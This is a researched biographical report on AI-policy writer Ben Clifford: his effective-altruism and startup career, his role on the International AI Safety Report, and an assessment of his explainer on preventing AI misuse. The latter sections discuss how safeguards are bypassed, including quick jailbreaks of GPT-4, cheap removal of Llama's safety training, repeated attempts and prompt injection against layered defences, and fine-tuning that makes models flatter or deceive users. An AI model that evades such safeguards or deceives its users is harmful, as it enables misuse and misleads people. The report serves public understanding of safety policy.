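# Ben Clifford: career and publications in AI governance

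## Who Ben Clifford is, and his career before AI policy

Ben Clifford is a British project manager and writer on AI policy. He is known for managing the International AI Safety Report ("the Report") and for writing an explainer on how to prevent the misuse of AI models. He is not Matt Clifford, who advised the UK prime minister on AI.

The Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science of AI risk; its interim edition was titled International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Clifford managed it from the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He wrote the explainer at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. The only details GovAI's short biography gives of his earlier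 career are that he founded a startup, ran sales teams and worked in product management.

Most of those jobs were connected to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how a given sum of money or a working life can do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. When Clifford joined, his part of the movement focused mainly on poverty and typically recommended charities that treat intestinal worms or hand out malaria nets. The movement's interests have since broadened. Giving What We Can, his first employer in it, now lists existential risk as a cause alongside global health and animal welfare.

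### Warwick and Giving What We Can

Clifford studied at the University of Warwick. According to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he became involved in effective altruism in 2011, when he started the university's chapter of Giving What We Can. Toby Ord, an Oxford research fellow, had founded Giving What We Can in December 2009. Its members pledge 10% of their lifetime earnings to charity, according to the University of Oxford.

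The student newspaper, The Boar, gives a later date and lists more founders. Its April 2012 article *Warwick students launch charitable organisation on campus* lists three students who had taken the pledge: Clifford, the second-year mathematician Callum Calvert and the doctoral student Chris Maughan. Their chapter was to be the fourth in the UK and launch on 1 May 2012. Both dates can be right if the three began organising in the autumn and launched in the spring. If not, the newspaper is more reliable, since its reporter was writing at the time and Clifford was looking back years later.

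Accounts of his degree also differ slightly. The Boar called him a Philosophy and Literature student, while GovAI lists a BA in Philosophy. Dunsby (2018) wrote in *Ben Clifford*, an August 2018 profile for the business site Startups.co.uk, that he had a first-class degree in philosophy. He may have switched course, or the later biographies may have shortened the degree's name. None of these sources gives a graduation year.

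Clifford interned at Giving What We Can in Oxford, and by the end of 2013 he had returned in a longer role. Giving What We Can's *The September Internship Part 2* quotes "Ben Clifford from Warwick" on the pleasure of meeting the team. Giving What We Can (2014) explained a jump in new members in the second half of 2013 by noting that many had heard of the pledge earlier, but that staff had no chance to follow up "until Ben joined us on Community".

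Dunsby calls this job "director of community", but it looks more junior in documents from the time. On 3 February 2014 Giving What We Can advertised for a permanent director at £18,000 to £30,000 a year (*Could you be our new Director of Community?*, 2014). On 28 April, in *Live Below the Line* (2014), a blog post about eating on £1 a day for five days to raise money for deworming, Clifford was still on "intern expenses", which he calculated put him in the richest 14% of the world. During 2014 the community work passed to a second intern and then to a member of staff. Clifford most likely did the director's work, or much of it, without holding the post.

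The job advert asked for someone happy to talk to up to 20 people a week, ask them outright for a tenth of their income, and keep 10 to 30 email conversations going at once. This approach seems to have worked. In its review of the second half of 2013, Giving What We Can (2014) counted more than 80 new members against a target of 60, and its staff were surprised by how much people appreciated being chased. The staff had also changed the sign-up process in those months, so nobody can say how much of the growth Clifford caused.

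### Software and Founders Pledge

The next four years are the least documented. Clifford became a web developer and, according to Dunsby, worked in start-ups in London and Paris. Just before his next charity job, he was in Ghana, building software that let people use educational websites offline. Neither Dunsby nor Clifford gives dates for the Ghana work or names the organisation behind it. The Org's *Ben Clifford*, an entry in an online staff directory, also lists a previous employer called Hubble, which his other biographies omit.

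By August 2018 Clifford was community director of Founders Pledge, a charity whose entrepreneur members commit money to effective causes. Dunsby put the membership at over 1,000 and the commitments at over $500 million. Clifford describes himself as an early employee but gives no start date. His job probably included a good deal of selling, since his successor at his next venture remembered him as the person who led sales. That would account for the mention of sales teams in GovAI's biography of him. The job also gave him many contacts among company founders, which he would soon need.

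### Tyve

In September 2019 Clifford started Tyve, a company that helped employees give to charity through their pay. The name is a respelling of "tithe". His co-founders were Ben Olsen, a software developer, and Sam Geals, a designer. He had met Olsen in 2016 at an effective altruism conference in Oxford, which he attended specifically to find a co-founder. On 18 December 2022 he published a post-mortem on the Forum, labelled as an unpolished draft, which is his fullest written account of his own work.

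Tyve used a British tax arrangement called payroll giving. The employer takes a donation out of an employee's salary before income tax, but after National Insurance, and an agency passes it to the charity. The EA Forum post *Payroll Giving (UK) or GAYE* gives the example of someone earning £60,000 a year who donates £1,500 and loses only £900 of take-home pay, because the top part of their salary is taxed at 40%. Ordinary donations get the same tax relief, but higher earners have to claim part of it back themselves.

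Clifford told investors that young employees wanted to work for companies with a purpose, that existing payroll-giving services were clumsy, and that the market was almost empty. He said 2% of people in the UK used payroll giving, compared with 30% in the United States. That comparison was shaky. The notes to *Ben Clifford of Tyve*, an undated podcast interview by Schaffrath, give the same two numbers as shares of all giving rather than of people. His successor later used a figure of 6–9% of adults for the UK, and was surprised to learn from a Forum reader that American payroll donations carry no special tax advantage. In 2022 Clifford wrote that he felt "pretty iffy" about most of the argument and could have seen some of its weakness when he made it.

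Five companies, all run by founders Clifford knew well, paid to join Tyve's trial. About half of their employees' donations went to charities that Tyve recommended based on research by Founders Pledge or the charity evaluator GiveWell. Clifford quit his job and raised £150,000 from private investors under a government scheme that gives tax relief for backing very young companies. He took an office in London and paid Tyve's three founders a basic salary. Ten more companies signed up within months, mostly from his existing network.

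Then the team ran out of companies in his network, and those that didn't already know him saw Tyve as a "nice to have". The team spent 14 days sending LinkedIn messages, every hour of the working day, to chief executives and personnel managers at every British startup with fewer than 500 employees. When that failed, they looked for another problem they could solve for personnel departments, such as recruiting from lower-income countries, but found nothing they thought they would be especially good at. They returned the remaining money to the investors, turned the company into a non-profit and kept it running as volunteers.

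Clifford reported that what was left still moved £15,000 a month from 150 users. In reply to a reader, he said the average was £75 from each employee and £25 from the employer.

150 × (£75 + £25) = £15,000 a month

A few people gave ten times the average, so the typical donation was smaller than £75. By December 2022 Tyve had handled £630,000, of which about £160,000, or 25%, went to recommended charities. The share had been twice as high in the trial, most likely because many early customers were founders who had signed the Founders Pledge and were already interested in effective giving, whereas later users increasingly supported whatever they liked.

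The £160,000 that went to recommended charities is slightly more than the investors put in, and the investors got some of their money back, so by a crude count the charities received more than the investors lost. That count leaves out the founders' time and treats every donation as new, but Clifford wrote that he could not tell how much of the money passing through Tyve would have been given anyway. He had the impression that a good number of users simply picked Tyve's top climate charity, which pleased him. A few others chose charities popular within effective altruism that Tyve had not recommended. He thought they might have been giving to those already, though their gifts are not included in the £160,000.

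The person who took over in January 2023, posting under the first name Raoul, was more hopeful. In Raoul (2023), *Rebooting Tyve, an effective giving startup*, he cited a survey in which 90% of users said they were giving more than before, and 86% of those supporting a recommended charity said they had first given to it through Tyve. These figures are self-reported, and the post also asked readers to introduce Tyve to their employers. His retention figures are more reliable because they are based on payments. Of the 20 companies on the platform at the end of 2020, 15 remained, and donations in December 2022 were 17% higher than a year earlier although no new company had joined.

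The two men also differed on why sales had stalled. Raoul emphasized the pandemic, when companies were worried about survival and remote work, and the monthly fee, which he abolished. Clifford, whose post-mortem never mentions the pandemic, blamed the design of the business: the founders wanted to move money to effective charities, but they were selling help with hiring and keeping staff. Once personnel managers decided that workplace giving didn't do much for hiring, Tyve had no product, and as a for-profit company it could not just give the service away and focus on raising donations. His first lesson was to "fall in love with the problem, not the solution", and his second was that he would set up similar projects as non-profits.

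He was equally critical of the idea that better technology would make people generous. He pointed out that anyone can give to the Against Malaria Foundation on its website in minutes, so inconvenience can't be what holds most people back. A traditional payroll-giving fundraiser had told him about going from table to table in an office with a paper form, giving five-minute pitches. The fundraiser had raised more in a day that way than Tyve did in several months. Another lesson was not to confuse "this should exist" with "people want this to exist". His last lesson was to ignore the others, since an American company called Deed appeared to be succeeding with much the same idea.

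Readers mostly agreed with him. One who had done similar customer research had found that committed effective altruists already had what they needed, while most other people gave small sums to express their values, with little regard for results. Another asked whether Tyve should have promoted causes that startups already cared about, as Deed did with climate change, instead of malaria nets. Clifford conceded that a climate pitch might have helped. But he thought British companies preferred gestures that felt more direct, such as recycling or vegetarian catering, and that some HR managers found it awkward to ask colleagues to donate.

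### The Centre for Effective Altruism and a course on alignment

His next known job was product manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had been the parent organisation of Giving What We Can when he worked there in 2014. His Forum profile gives no dates for the job and still lists the Centre as his employer years after he left. Tyve stopped seeking customers in late 2021, and he had probably joined the Centre by February 2023, because he explained a new Forum homepage setting to users in comments on an update from that month. He also looked after effectivealtruism.org, the movement's introductory website, and The Org credits him with a guidance platform for people early in their careers.

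While at the Centre, he took AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. A published version of the curriculum has eight weeks of readings, weekly discussions in groups of four to six, and a final project. It requires no background in machine learning and doesn't teach programming.

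In *Thread*, posted on 18 May 2023, Clifford (2023) asked other people on the Forum what the course had done for them. Several had enjoyed it but were not moved by it. One had hoped for more on whether AI threatens human survival and finished with much the same opinion as before. Another wanted more counter-arguments. Clifford said he now had a better sense of what alignment researchers were doing and of "how underdeveloped the field is". He had also become "much more motivated to work on making AI go well". He thought this was mainly because the course had made the problem concrete, but he found it hard to separate the course's effect from "recent events and other factors".

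## From GovAI to the UK AI Safety Institute and the International AI Safety Report

Clifford changed fields soon after writing about the course. GovAI says that, while at GovAI, he worked on the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His biographies give no start date, but the summit's date means he probably joined within six months of his Forum thread.

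GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) is the first dated source for the post. It lists Clifford as one of nine Research Scholars in an organisation of 25 people as of May 2024. Clifford's biography begins with "practical projects to strengthen AI safety and governance", while the other eight begin with a research topic, such as legal liability for AI systems or the EU's AI Act. Another Research Scholar, John Halstead, had also worked at Founders Pledge, Clifford's employer before Tyve.

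### Research Scholar or Seasonal Fellow

GovAI's Research Scholar role is a one-year visiting position open to practitioners as well as researchers. For 2024, GovAI wanted more people with experience of setting up "research-adjacent projects", and Clifford's experience fit that description.

The Seasonal Fellowships, held in summer and winter, are shorter and larger. They bring people who are new to AI governance or at an early stage in research to Oxford for three months to work on a research project and meet others in the field. GovAI hosted 24 fellows in 2023. In 2024, when 9,700 people applied, it hosted 36 fellows alongside 14 Research Scholars, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

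GovAI and the staff directory The Org both call Clifford a Research Scholar, and no source mentions a fellowship, so this report uses that title. Someone who had recently taken an introductory course sounds more like a fellow than a scholar, and Clifford could have done a fellowship first. Lennart Heim, who became a leading researcher on computing power and AI policy, started at GovAI as a Winter Fellow, then became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff. The titles are also easy to mix up because GovAI makes some scholars "Research Fellows" when they stay on.

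### Work on the summit and for AISI

GovAI's biography of Clifford mentions his work with the government on the summit and on AISI in half a sentence, without explaining what he did. The summit is presumably the Bletchley one, since the biography refers to the next, in May 2024, as the Seoul summit.

More is known about what GovAI did as an organisation. In 2023 it wrote memos for British policymakers and published an article by Heim and its director, Ben Garfinkel, on what the summit should try to achieve. It also lent people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AISI. GovAI described this as help with "implementation capacity", meaning that the ministry needed advice and also people to carry out the work. A former product manager who had run a company would have suited this work.

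The Org adds that Clifford contributed to policy memos and to work on risk management for the government. This fits GovAI's account of its own activities, but the directory entry is undated and cites no source, so the claim needs confirmation. The memos don't appear among GovAI's publications. GovAI listed more than 60 outputs for the fifteen months to March 2024, and Clifford is named only on the explainer on misuse, although GovAI shortened many of the author lists to "et al."

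### How the Report works

The Report originated at the same summit. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it, according to the UK government's 2024 notice *International AI Safety Report*. It was first called the "State of Science" report, the UK government said when the interim edition appeared. The Secretariat, which runs the process, still had that name in its email address in February 2026.

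The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* sets out the rules for the report. Two publications were planned for 2024, in the second and fourth quarters. The writers could cite research that had not been peer reviewed if it came from a high-quality source. They had to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. The Secretariat was to explore how the project might continue after 2024, ideally in time to announce a plan before the second publication.

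The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), presented the work of 75 experts in May 2024, six months after the commission and in time for the Seoul summit. The full edition was slightly late. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and the government published the report on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much stronger than any the report covered, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. In October 2025 the team began publishing short "Key Updates" between editions. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that AI was moving too fast for one report a year.

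Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put the number of experts behind the full edition at 96. The names at the front of the document add up as follows:

1 chair + 33 panel members + 30 writers + 32 senior advisers = 96

The 30 writers include a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and a lead writer, Daniel Privitera. The total excludes the ten members of the Secretariat: two at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and eight at AISI, including Clifford.

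The writers drafted the text under Bengio's leadership and had full discretion over its content. The advisory panel commented on the text but could not veto it. For the interim edition, the panel had one nominee each from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD added a nominee for the full edition. Panel members advise the Chair and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's official list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. If experts still disagree after trying to reach a consensus, the rules allow the Report to record the dissenting view. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the Report.

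More than 30 companies and civil-society organisations also reviewed the full edition, including Anthropic, Meta and GovAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review process for the second edition, published in February 2026. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The panel, the senior advisers and the outside organisations then read a combined draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The first edition probably went through a similar process, since it had the same groups of reviewers.

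The UK government (2025) described the Secretariat's job as "operational support". No published document breaks this down into tasks. With 30 writers and comments from 33 nominees, 32 advisers and dozens of organisations, much of the work must have been keeping people to a timetable and getting the right draft to the right readers. The scientific lead was responsible for questions about the content, which the full edition asks readers to send to both him and the Secretariat.

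The Report is not evidence of what Clifford thinks about AI. He wasn't one of its writers, and nobody attributes any part of the text to him. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't represent the views of any particular person who wrote it or advised on it. Its lack of policy recommendations doesn't show caution on his part either, since the rules required it to make none.

The assurances of independence come from people inside the project. In both editions, Bengio thanked the British government for its operational support and wrote that it was important to him that the government had agreed to the writers' complete independence. However, the government chose the Chair and hosted most of the Secretariat. GovAI was also well represented. It reviewed the full edition, Garfinkel and GovAI economics researcher Sam Manning were among the writers, and Clifford and Claire Dennis, both GovAI Research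 Scholars in May 2024, were in the Secretariat. These connections do not show that the Secretariat influenced the findings.

### What "project manager" covers

GovAI's biography is the best source for Clifford's role. It says he "was project manager" for the Report, which it calls by the interim edition's title, and mentions the presentation in Seoul. The interim edition lists only a "UK Government Secretariat" hosted by AISI, with no British names. The full edition lists Clifford among eight AISI names, in alphabetical order and without job titles.

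The Org describes him as project manager of the "International AI Safety Report", the full edition's title, which suggests he kept the job after the Seoul summit. But The Org also says the project involved 30 countries, the EU and the UN, without mentioning the OECD, which fits the interim edition better. The new title was already in occasional use by then, including in a foreword to the interim edition by South Korea's science minister.

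Jonathan Barry, one of the two Secretariat members at Mila, was also "a project manager for the report", according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Barry isn't named in the interim edition, which lists Benjamin Prud'homme as Mila's only representative in the Secretariat. Clifford may have been the sole project manager at first and shared the work later, or the two may have divided it between London and Quebec. Either way, it is safe to call Clifford the project manager of the interim edition and a member of the Secretariat for the full one.

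### Employee or secondee

Clifford appears under "AI Safety Institute" in the January 2025 list, which would normally mean that AISI employed him. He may instead have been on secondment, working there temporarily while another organisation continued to employ him.

GovAI often seconded staff. It sent people to the ministry in 2023, and it reported that some of its team worked part-time or full-time at the ministry and at AISI during 2024. It also said it offered "support" to the Report that year, but gave no details. Research Scholars could take secondments to gain policy experience, and they counted as GovAI staff even though their posts were described as "visiting".

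Two of Clifford's fellow scholars also had roles at AISI. Dennis, a former American diplomat, is in the same Secretariat list. The Oxford Martin School, where she is an affiliate, calls her a GovAI Research Scholar in an undated profile, *Claire Dennis*, that doesn't mention AISI. Ben Bucknall had been both a GovAI research scholar and a technical adviser at AISI "until recently", according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. So at least three of the nine scholars of May 2024 did some work for the institute, and being on an AISI list didn't require leaving GovAI.

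Secondment is the more likely explanation for the period up to the interim edition. GovAI still listed Clifford as staff in the month that edition came out, and The Org shows him holding both posts at once. His biography is less clear, because it places the summit and AISI work "at GovAI" but describes the Report in a separate sentence that doesn't mention an employer.

Clifford's position in the months after that is less clear. If he joined GovAI before the Bletchley summit, a one-year post would have ended by about November 2024, before the full edition appeared. GovAI may have extended it, or AISI may have hired him directly. He may also have left by then, and the list may credit everyone who worked on the edition. GovAI named the EU's AI Office, the think tank Demos and Google DeepMind as places where scholars went in 2024. It did not name AISI, but these were probably only examples.

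### After January 2025

The last dated source that places Clifford at AISI is the full edition of 29 January 2025. The institute changed its name sixteen days later, and no source shows whether he worked there after that.

The institute's name is a poor guide to dates. GovAI used "AI Security Institute" when describing secondments that took place in 2024, before the name changed in February 2025. On the institute's website, the February 2024 *Third progress report* appears under a banner announcing the new name. The Org's entry lists Clifford as "currently serving" at the AI Safety Institute, so it was most likely written before the change and never updated.

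The Secretariat remained at the institute. When the full edition came out, the government promised to keep providing the Secretariat until the Report had a suitable long-term international home, and a release from Bengio's office still placed it at the institute in February 2026 (International AI Safety Report, 2026). Clifford is not on the Secretariat's later staff lists in the October 2025 update, the November *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), or the second edition. The table follows the eight AISI members of January 2025 through those publications.

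| AISI member, January 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran Acar | – | – | – |
| Ben Clifford | – | – | – |
| Lambrini Das | listed | – | listed |
| Claire Dennis | listed | – | – |
| Freya Hempleman | listed | listed | listed |
| Hannah Merchant | listed | listed | listed |
| Rian Overy | – | – | – |
| Ben Snodin | – | – | – |

Clifford's absence was not unusual, since half of the original eight were missing by October. It also doesn't prove that he had left AISI. Das dropped off the November list and was back in February, and a person can move from the Secretariat to another team in the same institute. There was no list between January and October 2025 to narrow down when Clifford stopped.

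GovAI's website doesn't establish whether Clifford still works there. Its biography of him is undated and has the same text as the annual report from 2024. He isn't listed on the *Team* page, which has a 2026 copyright notice, and most of the other scholars from May 2024 aren't either, as one would expect of people in one-year posts. Of those scholars, only Halstead, now director of research, and Alan Chan, now a senior research fellow, are still on the staff.

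Someone skimming the names in the later editions could mistake Ben Bucknall for Clifford. Bucknall, a doctoral student at Oxford and former GovAI scholar, joined the writers for the 2025 updates and led a chapter of the second edition.

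## What Clifford argued about preventing AI misuse, and how it has held up

Clifford's main signed publication on AI is *Preventing AI Misuse*, a short explainer for policymakers that he wrote for GovAI's research blog as a Research Scholar. He describes six techniques that developers use to stop people from doing harm with general-purpose models, and concludes that none is wholly reliable. It dates from late 2023 or early 2024, since it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in autumn 2023, and GovAI counted the post among its publications up to March 2024.

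GovAI's blog posts represent their authors' views, not the organisation's, so readers can fairly attribute the argument to Clifford, which they can't do with the Report. Nine people, including Garfinkel, gave him feedback.

Clifford wrote when governments and companies had begun testing models for dangerous capabilities. He pointed out that tests only detect these capabilities, and that the developer must then remove them or stop users from using them. He left out watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, because it limits the damage after misuse has happened.

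### Six techniques and their costs

The earliest method, dataset filtering, happens before training. The developer runs a classifier (a program that sorts material into categories) over the training data and deletes whatever it labels harmful, so the model never learns from it. OpenAI removed sexual and violent content this way before training DALL-E 3. The drawback, according to Clifford, is that a developer who discovers a problem after training can no longer use this method.

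Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and Clifford calls it the main way companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce harmful output. The developer may supply examples of good answers to irresponsible requests. Alternatively, people or another AI model score the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind that score well. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. However, a fine-tuned model also refuses some harmless requests. In the Report's February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that too much training for human approval can make a model flatter or deceive its users.

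A system prompt is written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Clifford cites research in which a line telling the model to ignore harmful requests reduced harmful output. He mentions no drawbacks, and adding such a line takes little effort because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. But the model may not follow the instruction.

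Filters are classifiers that work alongside the model. An input filter blocks a dangerous request before the model answers it, and an output filter blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it. Developers train filters on human-labelled examples or use a language model as the judge. Filters sometimes block harmless material and, as Bengio and colleagues note, need extra computing power. The 2026 edition still rates them as very effective against misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks.

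In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to one request, a program scores them for something like potential harm, and the user sees only the best one. Clifford doesn't mention that the developer pays for every answer but uses only one. If all the answers are harmful, the user still gets a harmful one. His only example is WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, where OpenAI used the method to make answers more helpful and accurate. This shows that the method can improve answers in general, but it is weak evidence that the method prevents misuse.

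Monitoring-based restrictions target people who have already tried to misuse an AI system. If a filter keeps blocking the same user's requests, the company can warn the user, reduce their access or ban them. Its staff also learn where the other safeguards are weak. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, although Clifford suggests that companies could study overall patterns of misuse without having staff read individual users' data. Bengio and colleagues write that bans can also get in the way of useful safety research, and that some misuse is hard to detect.

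### The evidence he had

Clifford's figures describe models that are now about three years old. He reported that OpenAI had cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4. That is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many such responses remained. For instance, if an earlier model had broken the rules on 10 of every 100 test requests, an 82% cut would leave about 2.

The rest of his evidence suggested that misuse is hard to prevent. OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4, and users got around them within 24 hours of its release. Preventing misuse is even harder with models that anyone can download, which he called "open-source", because whoever runs one can switch off its filters and system prompt. In one study, undoing the safety fine-tuning on various versions of Meta's Llama cost less than $200. The developer also can't see what people do with a model after they download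 it.

### From weak safeguards to delayed release

Clifford's argument has four steps.

1. Existing safeguards are unreliable, especially for models that people can download.
2. The benefits of current models probably outweigh their harms anyway, partly because of the safeguards but largely because the models are limited. GPT-4's factual mistakes, for example, put a cap on its usefulness in a cyberattack.
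3. With a sufficiently powerful model, a single case of misuse could be catastrophic, such as a user building a biological weapon.
4. Developers may therefore have to hold back sufficiently dangerous models until they have better safeguards.

Clifford calls the last step "one possible implication" and says it applies only if models develop such capabilities. He then uses it to argue for research on safeguards, in a way that should also appeal to people who dislike delay. If unreliable safeguards will delay future releases, better ones would reduce harm and let companies release new models sooner.

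He also concedes that, in some cases, the safeguards of the time may not have justified the trouble they caused users. This follows from his view that the models were weak. If a model can't do much harm, a filter that blocks a student's harmless question may do more damage than it prevents.

Clifford presents a choice between releasing a model and holding it back. Anderljung and Hazell, who both commented on his post, had considered measures in between. In their own post, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they expected that developers would increasingly need to restrict access to some capabilities. The paper behind it, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, lists controls on who can use a model and for what, as well as filtering outputs or tracing them back to users. A developer could give vetted biologists a model that it withheld from everyone else. Waiting would then have fewer drawbacks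 than Clifford's version implies.

His example of GPT-4's mistakes is now the most dated part of his argument. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger security than the April one, and AISI had not planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing.

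The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The test therefore can't show whether safeguards fail. It does show that the best models are now competent enough to carry out cyberattacks, so safeguards have to stop attacks that GPT-4's own mistakes would have prevented.

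### Can layered safeguards be reliable enough?

Clifford assessed the techniques mostly one by one. Developers increasingly combine them, a strategy called defence-in-depth, so that a request that gets past one safeguard meets another. The case for this is partly arithmetic. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests, and each fails independently of the others:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1% of harmful requests get through

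Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in a CBS interview in September 2026. According to 龙's article for a Chinese financial news site, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, saying that each has holes but little gets through five slices with holes in different places.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. In the Report's November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to defeat each layer in turn got through several of them. Attackers can also keep trying. The update found that they succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, that would mean:

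1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

In other words, a defence that stops about 93% of single attempts can still fail half the time against someone who tries ten times.

That result is only indirect evidence about Clifford's subject. It comes from developers' reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. Often the attacker is a third party and the user is innocent. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats third-party attacks as a separate problem from misuse by the user. The rate had also been falling slightly, and it doesn't measure how often people get help with weapons from a model with dedicated filters for them.

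Monitoring matters more than its place at the end of Clifford's list suggests, because it can limit how many attempts a person gets. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone the company bans after ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, while someone who can make a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance. The benefit depends largely on whether a ban keeps that person out.

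Assessments from 2026 are mixed. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that many leading models resisted most of the attack techniques they described, but that new techniques kept appearing. They also found little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who often criticizes AI companies, is more positive about today's systems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that safeguards for these systems solve most of the problems in practice, apart from economic and social effects.

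Layered safeguards are probably good enough against fraud or offensive images, where stopping most attempts prevents most of the harm. Nobody has shown that they are good enough against biological weapons, where one successful attempt could be a disaster. Clifford drew a similar distinction.

### Can developers protect open-weight models?

Clifford said the existing techniques were "currently ineffective" for downloadable models. That is still largely true of filters, system prompts, rejection sampling and monitoring, because they depend on the developer running the model. It is also true of fine-tuning. Since then, researchers have worked on "unlearning", extra training meant to remove a dangerous ability, but Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can restore it.

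The exception is dataset filtering, which Clifford included among the techniques that don't work for downloadable models, although his reasons apply only to the others. He saw it as a drawback that filtering works only before training, but this also means that nobody can switch it off afterwards. It is also harder to misuse a model that never learned harmful information than one that learned to refuse to provide it. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than methods that try to suppress the knowledge later. The February 2026 edition also describes filtering as promising.

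Filtering training data also has limits. It works better on broad areas of knowledge, such as the knowledge needed to develop a weapon, than on narrow behaviour such as writing offensive text. Training datasets are huge and in many languages, classifiers make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful can depend on who is reading it. Removing too much also makes the data worse. Coding may be the hardest case, because attackers and legitimate programmers want largely the same abilities. A developer could hardly leave programming out of an open-weight model, though it might be able to leave out advanced virology without losing many customers.

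The case for open-weight models is strong because people can study them, adapt them and check results without asking a company's permission, and developers of closed models often adopt safety methods that researchers first tried on open ones. Clifford acknowledged "socially valuable advantages" but referred readers to another paper rather than weighing them against the risks. However, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

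The update put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, withholding a dangerous closed model may keep comparable capabilities from the public for less than a year. This weakens the case for delay, but it doesn't make safeguards on closed models pointless. The talk *Safeguards in 2025+* still lists them as a main goal in a world with strong open models, and says that protecting the open ones looks much more difficult.

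The benefits of most open-weight models probably justify the risk because, as Clifford argued of the models of 2023, they can't do catastrophic harm. The same reasoning counts against releasing the weights of a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, unless the developer has good evidence that filtering kept the model from gaining that ability.

### Should release wait?

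In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced a situation close to the one Clifford had imagined, when they could not rule out from their own testing that new models might help people create biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Companies had a reasonable case for releasing models without ruling out a danger. Failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one, and a delay would have kept useful models from many people who meant no harm. Companies also find some weaknesses only when people use a model, as Clifford said of monitoring. The same systems can also help defenders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects them to be among the best tools against malicious uses of AI by others.

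The case for waiting is that releasing too early could lead to an attack that nobody can undo, while waiting unnecessarily only means that the company loses revenue and its customers lose some months of use. People do attempt such things. Amodei said in his CBS interview that he reads reports every morning of people trying to use Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons.

By November 2026 Anthropic was acting much as Clifford had suggested. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to secure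 its weights and improve its alignment, but it is the pause on release that bears on Clifford's argument. Some news stories treated the two decisions as one, though Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished them.

In 2025 the companies added safeguards and went ahead. In 2026 Anthropic held back its next model because it judged that its safeguards were not ready, which is the bottleneck Clifford had described. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others to this work from the teams that build its models.

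Safeguards still cause the problems for users that Clifford worried about. Amodei said in the CBS interview that people mocked him almost daily over Anthropic's strict biology safeguards, and that biology students complained they couldn't use the model. He preferred the mockery to finding out that someone had used Claude to kill people. The students might have had the better argument when the model was GPT-4, but it is harder to agree with them now that companies can't rule out that their models would help someone make a weapon.

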